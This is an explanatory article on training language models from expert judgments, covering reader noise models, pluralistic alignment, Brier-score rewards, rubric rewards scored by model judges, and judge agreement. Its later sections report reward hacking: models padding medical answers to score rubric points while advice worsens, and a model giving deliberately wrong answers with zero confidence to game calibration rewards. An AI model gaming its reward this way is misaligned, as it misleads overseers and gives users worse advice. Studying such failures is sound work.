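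Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints*, modelled individual readers of scans of the joints at the base of the spine. In most of their data, two experts each read the scans three times without seeing their earlier answers. The model makes one prediction for the scan and adjusts it for each reader:

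$$\hat p_r(x)=A_r\,\hat p(x)$$

The matrix A_r records how often reader r reports a lesion when one is present and when none is. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability that a lesion is present, and the reader reports one in 80% of cases with a lesion and 5% of cases without. The chance that this reader reports a lesion is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 57.5%.

Unlike jury learning, this method assumes that each scan has one true answer, which readers sometimes miss. The system performed best with consensus labels, but these exist only where the readings agreed, so the result provides little evidence about contested scans.

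### Rewards for a named court or guideline

Sometimes experts disagree because they follow different rules, and the developer knows which rule each of them follows. The reward model can then take the rule as an input and score each answer separately under each rule, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, c). For the drug conviction, c would be the court, and for the small lung clot it would be the European or the American guideline. The loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model, except that comparisons made under one rule train only the scores for that rule.

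The experiment with helpful and harmless replies suggests how much this could help. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each instruction. The model trained only on harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful reply in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 25% for the model trained on the mixture. The model trained only on helpfulness comparisons judged helpfulness correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the mixture model. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so this approach depends on choosing the right c. A lawyer can't provide c if their court has not ruled on the drug question.

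A model can also reach the results a rule requires without following the rule. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models apply an organisation's policy and found that, in one field, models with very different decision processes had similar accuracy. A developer should therefore test models on unusual cases where the rule and a plausible shortcut lead to different answers.

Special training may be unnecessary if naming the rule in the prompt works well enough. *VITAL* (2025), a healthcare benchmark, found that plain prompting did better than *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a method that combines a main model with smaller models that represent particular communities.

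### Three goals for a model

These methods serve different goals, whose usual names come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). One of these names, "Overton", refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable.

| Goal | Answer about the small lung clot |
|---|---|
| *Overton pluralism*: show the range of reasonable views | Explains the case for anticoagulants and the case for monitoring |
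| *Steerable pluralism*: follow a chosen view | Applies the American guideline when the doctor asks for it |
| *Distributional pluralism*: match a population | Recommends anticoagulants in 60% of repeated answers if 60% of cardiologists would |

Conditional rewards are meant for the steerable goal, and soft labels for the distributional one. For the Overton goal, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to include several perspectives in its answers.

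*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested the distributional goal with 25 physicians and 50 invented dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes. The study put each dilemma ten times to each of 12 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and its consistency had almost no relation to how divided the physicians were. The models came closer to the Overton goal, because they often acknowledged considerations on both sides.

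If the model gave each answer as often as physicians voted for it, each patient's advice would again depend on chance. A fairer model would give identical patients the same answer and tell them how doctors are divided. Training it to do this requires a reward for reporting the division accurately.

### The Brier score

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, can provide that reward. The model states a probability q that a randomly chosen litigator would settle. The developer then asks one litigator and sets v to 1 for settling or 0 for trial. The penalty is (q − v)². If the true share in favour of settling is p, the expected penalty is

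$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The model can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. With a true 60/40 split, the expected penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.33 for stating 90%, so small errors increase the penalty very little.

Ordinary GRPO can undo this property. Suppose it compares an estimate that 60% of litigators favour settling with an estimate of 90%, and scores both against a single litigator's vote. If that litigator favours settling, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.01, and the adjusted scores are −1 and +1. If the litigator favours trial, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.81, and the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. The 90% estimate is better by 0.15 in the first case and worse by 0.45 in the second, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two margins equal. Since 60% of litigators actually favour settling, the 90%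 estimate gets an average adjusted score of +0.2, and training pushes the model to exaggerate the majority. Averaging each penalty over the whole panel before comparing the estimates solves the problem, as does leaving out the division.

The score also fails if the model can choose what it makes a prediction about. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions and state its confidence, with the Brier score as the only reward. The stated confidence became almost perfectly accurate because the model gave wrong answers and assigned them a confidence near zero. It got 0% of the test questions right in one set, while a model also rewarded for correct answers got 63% right. A legal model could similarly write absurd memos and correctly predict that no litigator would endorse them.

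*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the two rewards. For the memos, the combined reward would be

$$R=v-(q-v)^2$$

where v is now 1 if a randomly chosen litigator endorses the memo and q is the model's stated probability of that endorsement. If the model states the true share p, its expected reward is p². Memo A earns 0.36 and Memo B earns 0.16, so the model has a reason to write the more popular memo and to report its support honestly. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities, but it can outweigh the reward for a good answer. With that penalty, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of about −0.23, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

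### Objections to representing disagreement

Clients usually need one recommendation because they have to choose, for example, between settling a lawsuit and going to trial. The combined reward allows a memo to advise settling and add that about two in five litigators would go to trial. But the vote share doesn't show which option suits a particular client. A company that could not survive a large loss should care more about why those litigators would accept the risk than about how many others agree with them.

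Mentioning a minority view may also give it too much authority. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) had five language models answer yes-or-no questions from fixed evidence, then told them that an expert disagreed, without giving a reason. Their accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. Patients may react differently, but the result is a reason not to write "experts disagree" without further detail.

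Stating what share of experts hold a view helps keep readers from overestimating its support, because "one judge in seven" sounds much weaker than "some judges". An answer that lists every reasonable view without numbers leaves this information out, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges that it may be hard to define which views are reasonable. Requiring a minimum level of support would exclude cranks, but a 20% cut-off would also exclude a lone dissenter on a seven-judge panel.

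The shares depend on whom the developer asks. A panel on back pain would probably divide differently if it included physiotherapists as well as surgeons. Jury learning makes this choice explicit but doesn't determine who should be included. In Gordon and colleagues' study, the moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data. Chandak and colleagues' panel was based in the United States, and physicians elsewhere might weigh a patient's wishes against the family's differently.

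Small panels also give imprecise estimates of the share of experts who hold a view. A three-to-two vote is compatible with support of anywhere from about 15% to 95% among all litigators. Even with 25 physicians, a 60% share has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. A model can improve on this by learning from many similar cases, but the developer should check the model's estimates against votes from panels excluded from training.

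The most serious objection is that a vote share can include annotators' mistakes. Singh and colleagues argue that the distribution of votes is the correct target when annotators legitimately disagree. That may be true of politeness, but a person who labels a blurry photo of a cat as a dog is wrong. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) shows images whose soft labels indicate uncertainty because annotators made errors, although no annotator had reported being unsure.

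The Brier score rewards a model for predicting experts' errors as much as for predicting their reasonable differences. If two of five litigators recommend trial only because they overlooked a filing deadline, the model will learn to tell clients that 40% of litigators would recommend trial. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the experts the facts they missed and collecting their votes again. They can also have each expert judge the same case more than once, as in Jamaludin and colleagues' study, and count only the verdicts that the expert gives every time. This removes careless slips, but an expert with a lasting misconception will repeat the wrong verdict.

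## Rubrics scored by a model

Majority votes and soft labels both require experts to judge individual answers, which costs too much to do millions of times. With a *rubric*, an expert considers each question only once, listing what a good answer should contain and how much each item matters. A model judge then checks every new answer against the list. This makes training affordable, but the expert's view on any disputed point can become part of the reward.

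### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has. If the only criterion is that the final number equals 77, the formula gives the same verifiable reward as the script for summing prime numbers.

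Suppose one of the three litigators who favour settling writes a rubric for the company's question, and a model judge applies it to both memos.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A (settle) | Memo B (trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the legal point that courts have not settled | 5 | Met | Met |
| Recommends settling | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Estimates the likely range of damages | 3 | Not met | Met |
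| States what a trial would cost | 2 | Met | Met |

Memo A earns 12 of the 15 points, for a reward of 0.80, and Memo B earns 10, for a reward of 0.67.

Many rubrics also subtract points for mistakes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from HealthBench, which awards seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and subtracts eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The formula above fails with negative weights. The two weights here add up to −1, so a perfect answer would score 7/−1, or −7. Agnoli and colleagues divide by the highest total an answer could earn, which gives the perfect answer a score of 1. Gunjal and colleagues instead word such criteria positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that every weight is positive.

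The judge can also read the whole rubric and give the answer one overall score, for example from 1 to 10. It can then mark down a memo that meets every criterion but contradicts itself, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) gave their judges the criteria without the weights, so the weights could not directly affect the score.

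A model judge costs far less than an expert. Liu and colleagues paid 99 cents for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to give each of 6,400 answers an overall score. At four minutes an answer and $100 an hour, physicians would have cost about $43,000.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on about 20,000 medical questions. Few medical questions come with a rubric, so GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, wrote one for each question from a reference answer. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average, and GPT-4o labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using GRPO with 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

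For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained another copy of the model with the same judge but no rubric, so the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric-trained model, which used one overall score based on the rubric, scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench in relative terms. The weighted sum was easier to inspect, but they found that fixed weights could be brittle. A generic rubric for all questions, with criteria such as "response is concise", did worse than question-specific ones.

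GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so the trained models may have learned to write answers that this particular grader scores highly. The comparison model could have learned this too, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 of HealthBench's own questions and tested on 1,000 others. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, so the researchers could compare them with model-written ones.

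| How the judge scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall impression, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A gap of 0.3 points on 1,000 questions is too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed comparison with a reference answer. The gap between physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones is also too small to interpret. What appears to be the same training setup scored 37.2% in another of their experiments, so a difference of about a point could be chance.

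Access to a reference answer improved model-written rubrics by about four points, which suggests that the expert's knowledge matters more than who turns it into criteria. The importance labels had no visible benefit, since training scored 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. If most good answers meet most of the criteria, changing the weights will rarely change which answer scores highest, but on a disputed question the weight of a single criterion can decide the order.

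### How a rubric takes sides

One rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' medical training data concerns a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question gives his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, as 40, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. An essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 milliequivalents. Another requires it to show that 40 × 65 × 0.3 equals 780, the amount for a full correction.

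The patient's other blood values imply a base deficit of about 23, not 40. The model that wrote the rubric had turned one debatable answer into a list of requirements, so a doctor who noticed the discrepancy and recalculated would lose points, as would one who preferred a smaller first dose.

The litigators' rubric has the same problem. If one of the two litigators who favour trial had written it, the second criterion might have been "recommends going to trial". Memo A's reward would then fall from 0.80 to 0.47, and Memo B's would rise from 0.67 to 1. The reward depends on which of the five wrote the rubric, and the training data doesn't record that the others might have disagreed.

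A rubric can also favour one side without mentioning the recommendation. A rubric that gives five points for explaining what the client could lose at trial, and one point for explaining what the client gives up by settling, will reward cautious memos. Leaving out the second criterion would have a similar effect.

Vague wording doesn't solve the problem, because it moves the choice from the rubric's author to the model judge. Under a neutral-sounding criterion such as "recommends appropriate treatment", the judge has to decide whether anticoagulants are appropriate for the patient with the small lung clot. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) adds that a rubric's wording and formatting, and even the format in which the judge must reply, can affect the scores. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) lists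 further choices that affect the quality of the reward, including how finely to divide the criteria. Splitting one five-point item into three five-point items, for example, triples its weight.

Precise criteria work well when an authority has already settled the question. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, used such a rubric to train a model on a West Virginia tax case. The rubric checks whether the model applies the right section of the state code and explains that the true object of the service was counting inventory, not processing data. The court had already ruled, so the rubric's author didn't have to choose a side.

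*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures on professional rubrics. The researchers recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria. The writers placed each criterion on one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then gave it a weight between −10 and 10. The researchers asked for criteria that most readers would apply in the same way. They also encouraged writers to indicate the relevant jurisdiction, which removes disputes like the one between the Boston and Chicago courts.

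After a second expert had reviewed and edited the rubrics, an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. The typical legal rubric has 17 criteria, so at that rate it would contain about one that the independent expert rejects. The acceptance rate probably overstates agreement, because the expert was judging criteria that someone else had written. A litigator who would have written the opposite criterion might still accept "recommends settling" as reasonable. A better test would have two experts independently write rubrics for the same question.

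Developers can write rubrics that leave room for disagreement. For example, they can replace "recommends settling" with "recommends a course and gives the best reason for the alternative". Either memo could satisfy the new criterion, which resembles the HealthBench criteria on which physicians agreed even when the medicine was uncertain.

Another option is to have all five litigators write rubrics and average the rewards. If they differ only on the second criterion, three would give its five points to Memo A and two would give them to Memo B. On average, Memo A would get three points for its recommendation and Memo B would get two. Memo A's reward would then be 0.67 and Memo B's 0.80, because Memo B's damages estimate would outweigh the narrow preference for settling. This requires five rubrics instead of one, but only for questions where the developer expects a serious dispute.

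### Rewards from one reference answer

In a simpler method, an expert writes one good reference answer to each question instead of criteria, and a model judge scores new answers by how well they match it. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a judge with 7 billion parameters that gave probabilities as rewards instead of a plain yes or no. They report that a model of the same size, trained with these rewards, outperformed one ten times larger by 8.6%. The method relies on their finding that strong models and people mostly agree about whether an answer is correct when they can see the reference answer.

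That agreement doesn't make a one-sided reference answer any fairer.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, remove the judge as well. In their method, JEPO, the model writes out its reasoning, z, and training then makes reasoning more likely if it raises the probability of the reference answer, y*. The quantity that training increases is the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\le\;\log\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

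The right-hand side is the log of the total probability that the model gives the reference answer, averaged over its possible reasoning. It is hard to estimate directly, so JEPO raises a lower bound on it.

Tang and colleagues designed the method for long answers such as mathematical proofs, which a program can't easily check against a known answer. A theorem may have many proofs, but a correct reference proof at least leads the model towards something true. In the company's lawsuit, the method would discourage any reasoning that makes the reference memo less likely, including sound arguments for settling.

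A rubric that a model derives from the same memo would also reflect the memo author's opinion, but a reviewer could find the line "recommends going to trial" and delete it. The opinion is harder to remove from a reference answer because it shapes the whole text.

### When a judge matches the experts

Before using a model judge, developers usually check whether it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. HealthBench measures this with *macro-F1*. For each verdict c, "met" or "not met", the F1 score is

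$$F1_c=\frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c+FP_c+FN_c}$$

Here TP_c is the number of times the judge and the physician both give verdict c, FP_c is the number of times only the judge gives it, and FN_c is the number of times only the physician does. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. *ClinConsensus* explains that this counts both verdicts equally, so a judge can't score well just by giving the more common one.

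For the two doctors who checked 100 answers for safety, the F1 score in the mixed batch was 0.90 for both verdicts, so macro-F1 was also 0.90. In the mostly safe batch, they still agreed on 90% of the answers, but F1 was 0.95 for "safe" and only 0.29 for "unsafe", so macro-F1 fell to 0.62.

OpenAI's HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, scored a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples and got 0.707, compared with 0.681 between physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way of building medical models, reports a similar result for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade answers to 101 legal and financial questions. For GDPval, OpenAI compared an automated grader with the professionals who ranked pieces of work.

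| Test and judge | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench sample, GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| HealthBench, Gemma-4-31B | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| PRBench, GPT-4.1 | Macro-F1 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| PRBench, GPT-4.1 | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| GDPval, OpenAI's grader | Agreement | 66% | 71% |

The model judges nearly match the experts on HealthBench and PRBench, and sometimes do slightly better. The gap on GDPval is larger than it looks, because the automated grader's agreement above the 50% expected by chance was about three quarters of the experts'.

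Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mostly reflects a limit set by disagreement among the physicians, since no judge can agree with two physicians who give opposite verdicts. They point out that agreement between physicians also varied by subject, from 0.57 to 0.73, and suggest testing graders separately on the cases that divide physicians.

A model judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still be a poor source of rewards. Suppose each expert departs from the profession's usual verdict on 20% of answers, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 68% of answers (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each expert on 80%. A judge that agrees with each expert on only 68%, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, must depart from the usual verdict on 20% of answers, as often as a single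 expert does.

The judge's mistakes do more harm in training, though. When many experts share the grading, their individual quirks partly cancel out, but a single judge applies the same quirks to every answer, and the policy can learn them.

*MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B agreed with physicians about as well as GPT-4.1 did, but the two judges can still score the same model differently. When Gemma graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it gave scores 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published ones on the full HealthBench test and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on as a group. GRPO cancels out a judge's general leniency but not leniency that varies with the type of criterion, so training against each judge would produce a somewhat different model.

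Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed a more formal check in 2025, the *alternative annotator test*, for deciding whether a model can replace human graders. It needs at least three human graders and works as follows:

1. Set one expert aside. For each answer, measure how well that expert's verdict matches the verdicts of the remaining experts.
2. Measure how well the model's verdict matches those same experts.
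3. Compare how often the model does at least as well as the expert with how often the expert does at least as well as the model. The model wins if a statistical test shows that its rate is no more than a set margin below the expert's.
4. Repeat this for every expert. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin reflects the money and time the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the graders are experts. The test is stricter than comparing two averages because it requires evidence that the model is good enough, so a model can't pass merely because the data are too sparse to show a difference. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a more forgiving rule. A judge passes if the 95% confidence interval for its macro-F1 includes the average for three senior physicians, or if its macro-F1 is no lower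 than their lower quartile. A smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the first condition easier to meet.

A judge can pass the alternative annotator test without ever giving the answer that a minority of experts prefers. Suppose the same three of the five litigators always disagree with the other two, and the judge always sides with the three. When the test leaves out one of the two dissenters, the judge agrees with three of the remaining four lawyers, while the dissenter agrees with only one. When it leaves out one of the three, the judge and that lawyer give identical verdicts, and the margin turns the tie into a win for the judge. Given enough cases, the judge beats all five litigators.

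### Judges that prefer model writing

A model judge that agrees with experts on a checklist may still fail to recognise expert work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, which Meta published in September 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues found that model judges usually preferred AI-written sections of research papers to the originals. The researchers took good computer science papers and removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of about the same length. The same two models then judged each pair in both orders, in case they favoured whichever version came first.

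The judges preferred the model-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it. When GPT-5.6 wrote rubrics for the task, the model-written sections scored higher every time.

The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. A model could satisfy them by summarizing the whole paper in the introduction, while human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. A lawyer who omits three weak arguments to focus on the strongest would lose points under a similar rubric.

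The experiment was based on the assumption that the human originals were better, but no independent readers compared them blind with the models' versions, so some of the judges' preferences may have been right. The 100% result is still hard to accept as a measure of quality, because it would mean that no author in the sample wrote a better section than the models did.

To fix the judge, Li and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that human sections would score higher. On five papers held out of this process, the average gap went from 4.2 points in favour of the model's sections to about 2.8 in favour of the human ones. They then trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, with the new rubrics. The researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 in a blind comparison using their own papers. The test was small, the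 judges had a stake in the result, and the trained model wasn't compared with human writers.

The method could work for professional documents. A law firm could use its best past memos as the examples and learn rubrics that score them above a model's drafts. But the rubrics would reward anything that distinguishes the firm's memos, including a habit of recommending settlement in cases that other firms would take to trial.

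### Choosing and combining judges

Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge affects the trained model. They trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B-Base, five times on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, with the same rubrics but a different judge each time. Its HealthBench score was 0.257 before training. Afterwards it ranged from 0.296 with Google's Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini, so the worst judge produced about half the improvement of the best.

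Averaging the scores of two judges, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.1 (a Chinese open model), didn't help. It produced a score of 0.307, between the results for each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338).

The researchers then added two refinements. The first gives more weight to more confident judges. It uses the probability that a judge assigned to each rating from 1 to 5, rather than only the judge's final rating. If these probabilities give an average rating of E and a variance of V, the judge's rating counts as E with a weight of 1/(1 + V). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and another splits it evenly between 2 and 4. The first has a weight of 1. The second has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so the combined rating is (4 + 1.5)/1.5, or about 3.7.

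The second refinement drops answers on which the judges strongly disagree. In the medical experiments, an answer counted as disputed if its two ratings differed by more than 1.2 points. Its reward then became the average reward of the other answers in its group, which made its adjusted score zero. For example, if three undisputed answers have rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, a disputed fourth answer gets 0.6, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

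With both refinements, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini together produced a score of 0.364, the best result in the study. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the test. To check whether this affected the score, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another company, regrade the same answers.

| Judges used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both refinements | 36.35% | 35.45% |
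| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed answers dropped | 34.68% | 32.18% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.89% | 30.80% |
| DeepSeek alone | 33.81% | 33.15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct alone | 30.95% | 29.00% |
| Gemini alone | 29.64% | 28.45% |

The best pair stayed in first place, 2.3 points ahead of the best single judge. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini alone lost three points, which suggests it had partly learned to score well with that particular judge. The Gemini and DeepSeek pair fell behind DeepSeek alone, so the regrading supports only one of the two combinations.

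Chance differences between training runs also make these results uncertain. The published margins of error for HealthBench cover the choice of test questions, not variation between training runs. In one comparison on 1,000 questions, dropping no answers gave a score of 0.314, dropping 2% gave 0.273, and dropping 5% gave 0.330. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% of the answers should lower the score and dropping another 3% should raise it above its starting level. Much of that variation is probably luck, and it is larger than the winning pair's lead. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test for which the researchers did repeat the training, the pair's advantage over single judges was not statistically significant.

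Liu and colleagues also examined the judges' disagreements in four additional runs, which paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. The method dropped about a quarter of the 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those dropped. Most of the disagreement was therefore level noise, with GPT-4o-mini more lenient than the DeepSeek model. Correcting each judge's ratings for its usual severity might keep many of these answers in training.

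One of the dropped answers concerned a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. An essential criterion required the answer to say that nobody should override the refusal. The model's answer clearly violated this criterion by arguing that overriding the refusal could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. The rubric already contained an answer to the ethical question, and the judges differed only in how strictly they applied it.

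Disagreement between judges is thus a poor guide to disagreement between experts. If a rubric for the small lung clot requires the answer to recommend anticoagulants, both judges will probably mark down an answer that recommends monitoring. The method then keeps that answer, and the model learns one side of a real medical dispute. If the criterion is "recommends appropriate treatment", the judges may split and the method will discard the answer. The model then learns nothing from it about a question on which patients need careful advice.

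Liu and colleagues warn that this method could also discard answers in which one judge correctly noticed a danger that the other missed. Developers who use it could ask specialists to review a sample of the discarded answers and identify whether a judge made a mistake, the criterion was vague, or the profession is divided.

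## How training exploits a flawed reward

Even if a judge agrees with doctors about most answers, using its scores as the reward can still make a model worse. Answers that score well without being good are rare at first, but training makes them more common. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

Suppose typical answers earn a reward of 0.5, but one in 1,000 earns 1.0 for useless padding. Someone who checked 100 answers before training would have a 90% chance of seeing no padded ones. But the policy that best maximizes this reward minus the divergence penalty would pad 13% of its answers with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, and 99.6% with β = 0.04.

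Training on a flawed reward can improve a model before making it worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Alibaba model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge from Anthropic graded the same test answers. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%.

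### Higher coverage, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) describes a larger decline. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a smaller Alibaba model, for 300 steps on medical questions, each with about 30 criteria. ByteDance's Doubao-mini checked the answers against the criteria, and the reward was the usual weighted sum.

The researchers then gave the model two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* measures how well it met the criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* measures how well it met the criteria that physicians had agreed on as a group, which the researchers kept out of training.

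Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same thing happened in all three training runs and in a model twice the size. When the researchers repeated the training and saved the model along the way, appropriateness fell quickly, from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

Answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. Under one of them, an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it might distract the user from seeking care.

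A weighted sum encourages answers that miss a critical criterion because points for easy criteria can make up for the loss. Deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. GRPO makes this worse because if all eight answers in a group miss the critical decision, the easy criteria alone determine which answers training encourages.

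The researchers could detect this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 questions and scored them again. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its most important sentence if it also gained a medical term.

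### Grouping the criteria

The proposed remedy puts related criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here I_k is the set of criteria in group k, and q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. W_k is the group's total weight, ignoring minus signs.

Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby gives five points for saying when a fever needs urgent care and one point for meeting each of ten minor criteria. A short answer that meets the main criterion and four minor ones earns 9 of 15 points, or 0.60. A long answer that misses the main criterion but meets all ten minor ones earns 10 of 15, or 0.67. The order reverses if the rubric groups the main criterion with three minor ones about warning signs, puts the other seven in a second group, and awards a group's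 points only when an answer meets every criterion in it. If the short answer meets all of the first group, it earns 8 of 15, or 0.53, and the long one earns 7 of 15, or 0.47.

In the full method, a model also rewrites each group as a short description with a *failure clause*, which specifies a fault such as delaying urgent care. An answer with that fault gets none of the group's points, whatever else it contains.

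Training with these groups produced a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8. Both were better than with the ordinary sum, but appropriateness was far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points from different groups are added together, so adding material could still raise the reward, and the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both coverage and appropriateness. Its macro-F1 agreement with physicians on HealthBench was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. No doctors compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

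The researchers also changed other parts of the training to see what caused the decline.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria tripled and formatting ignored | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a divergence penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Sum, with one added appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
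| Groups, with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups and the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length was not the main cause. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, though, so length may have contributed. The divergence penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but only by keeping the model from learning much.

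The choice of judge doesn't explain the decline either. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, gave lower scores overall, but its scores for appropriateness also fell, from 33.7 to 14.4.

To test the data, the researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate published responses, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. The copy scored 66.3 for appropriateness, higher than any version trained by reinforcement learning, and its coverage was about the same as that of the rewritten groups. Rubric scores may therefore be good enough for choosing among six answers even when they are a poor target for hundreds of training steps. The copy may also have done well because whoever wrote the responses was skilled.

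Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so the way the reward combines criteria explains about a third of the decline. Asking the judge for one overall score did at least as well, so developers may not need to group the criteria.
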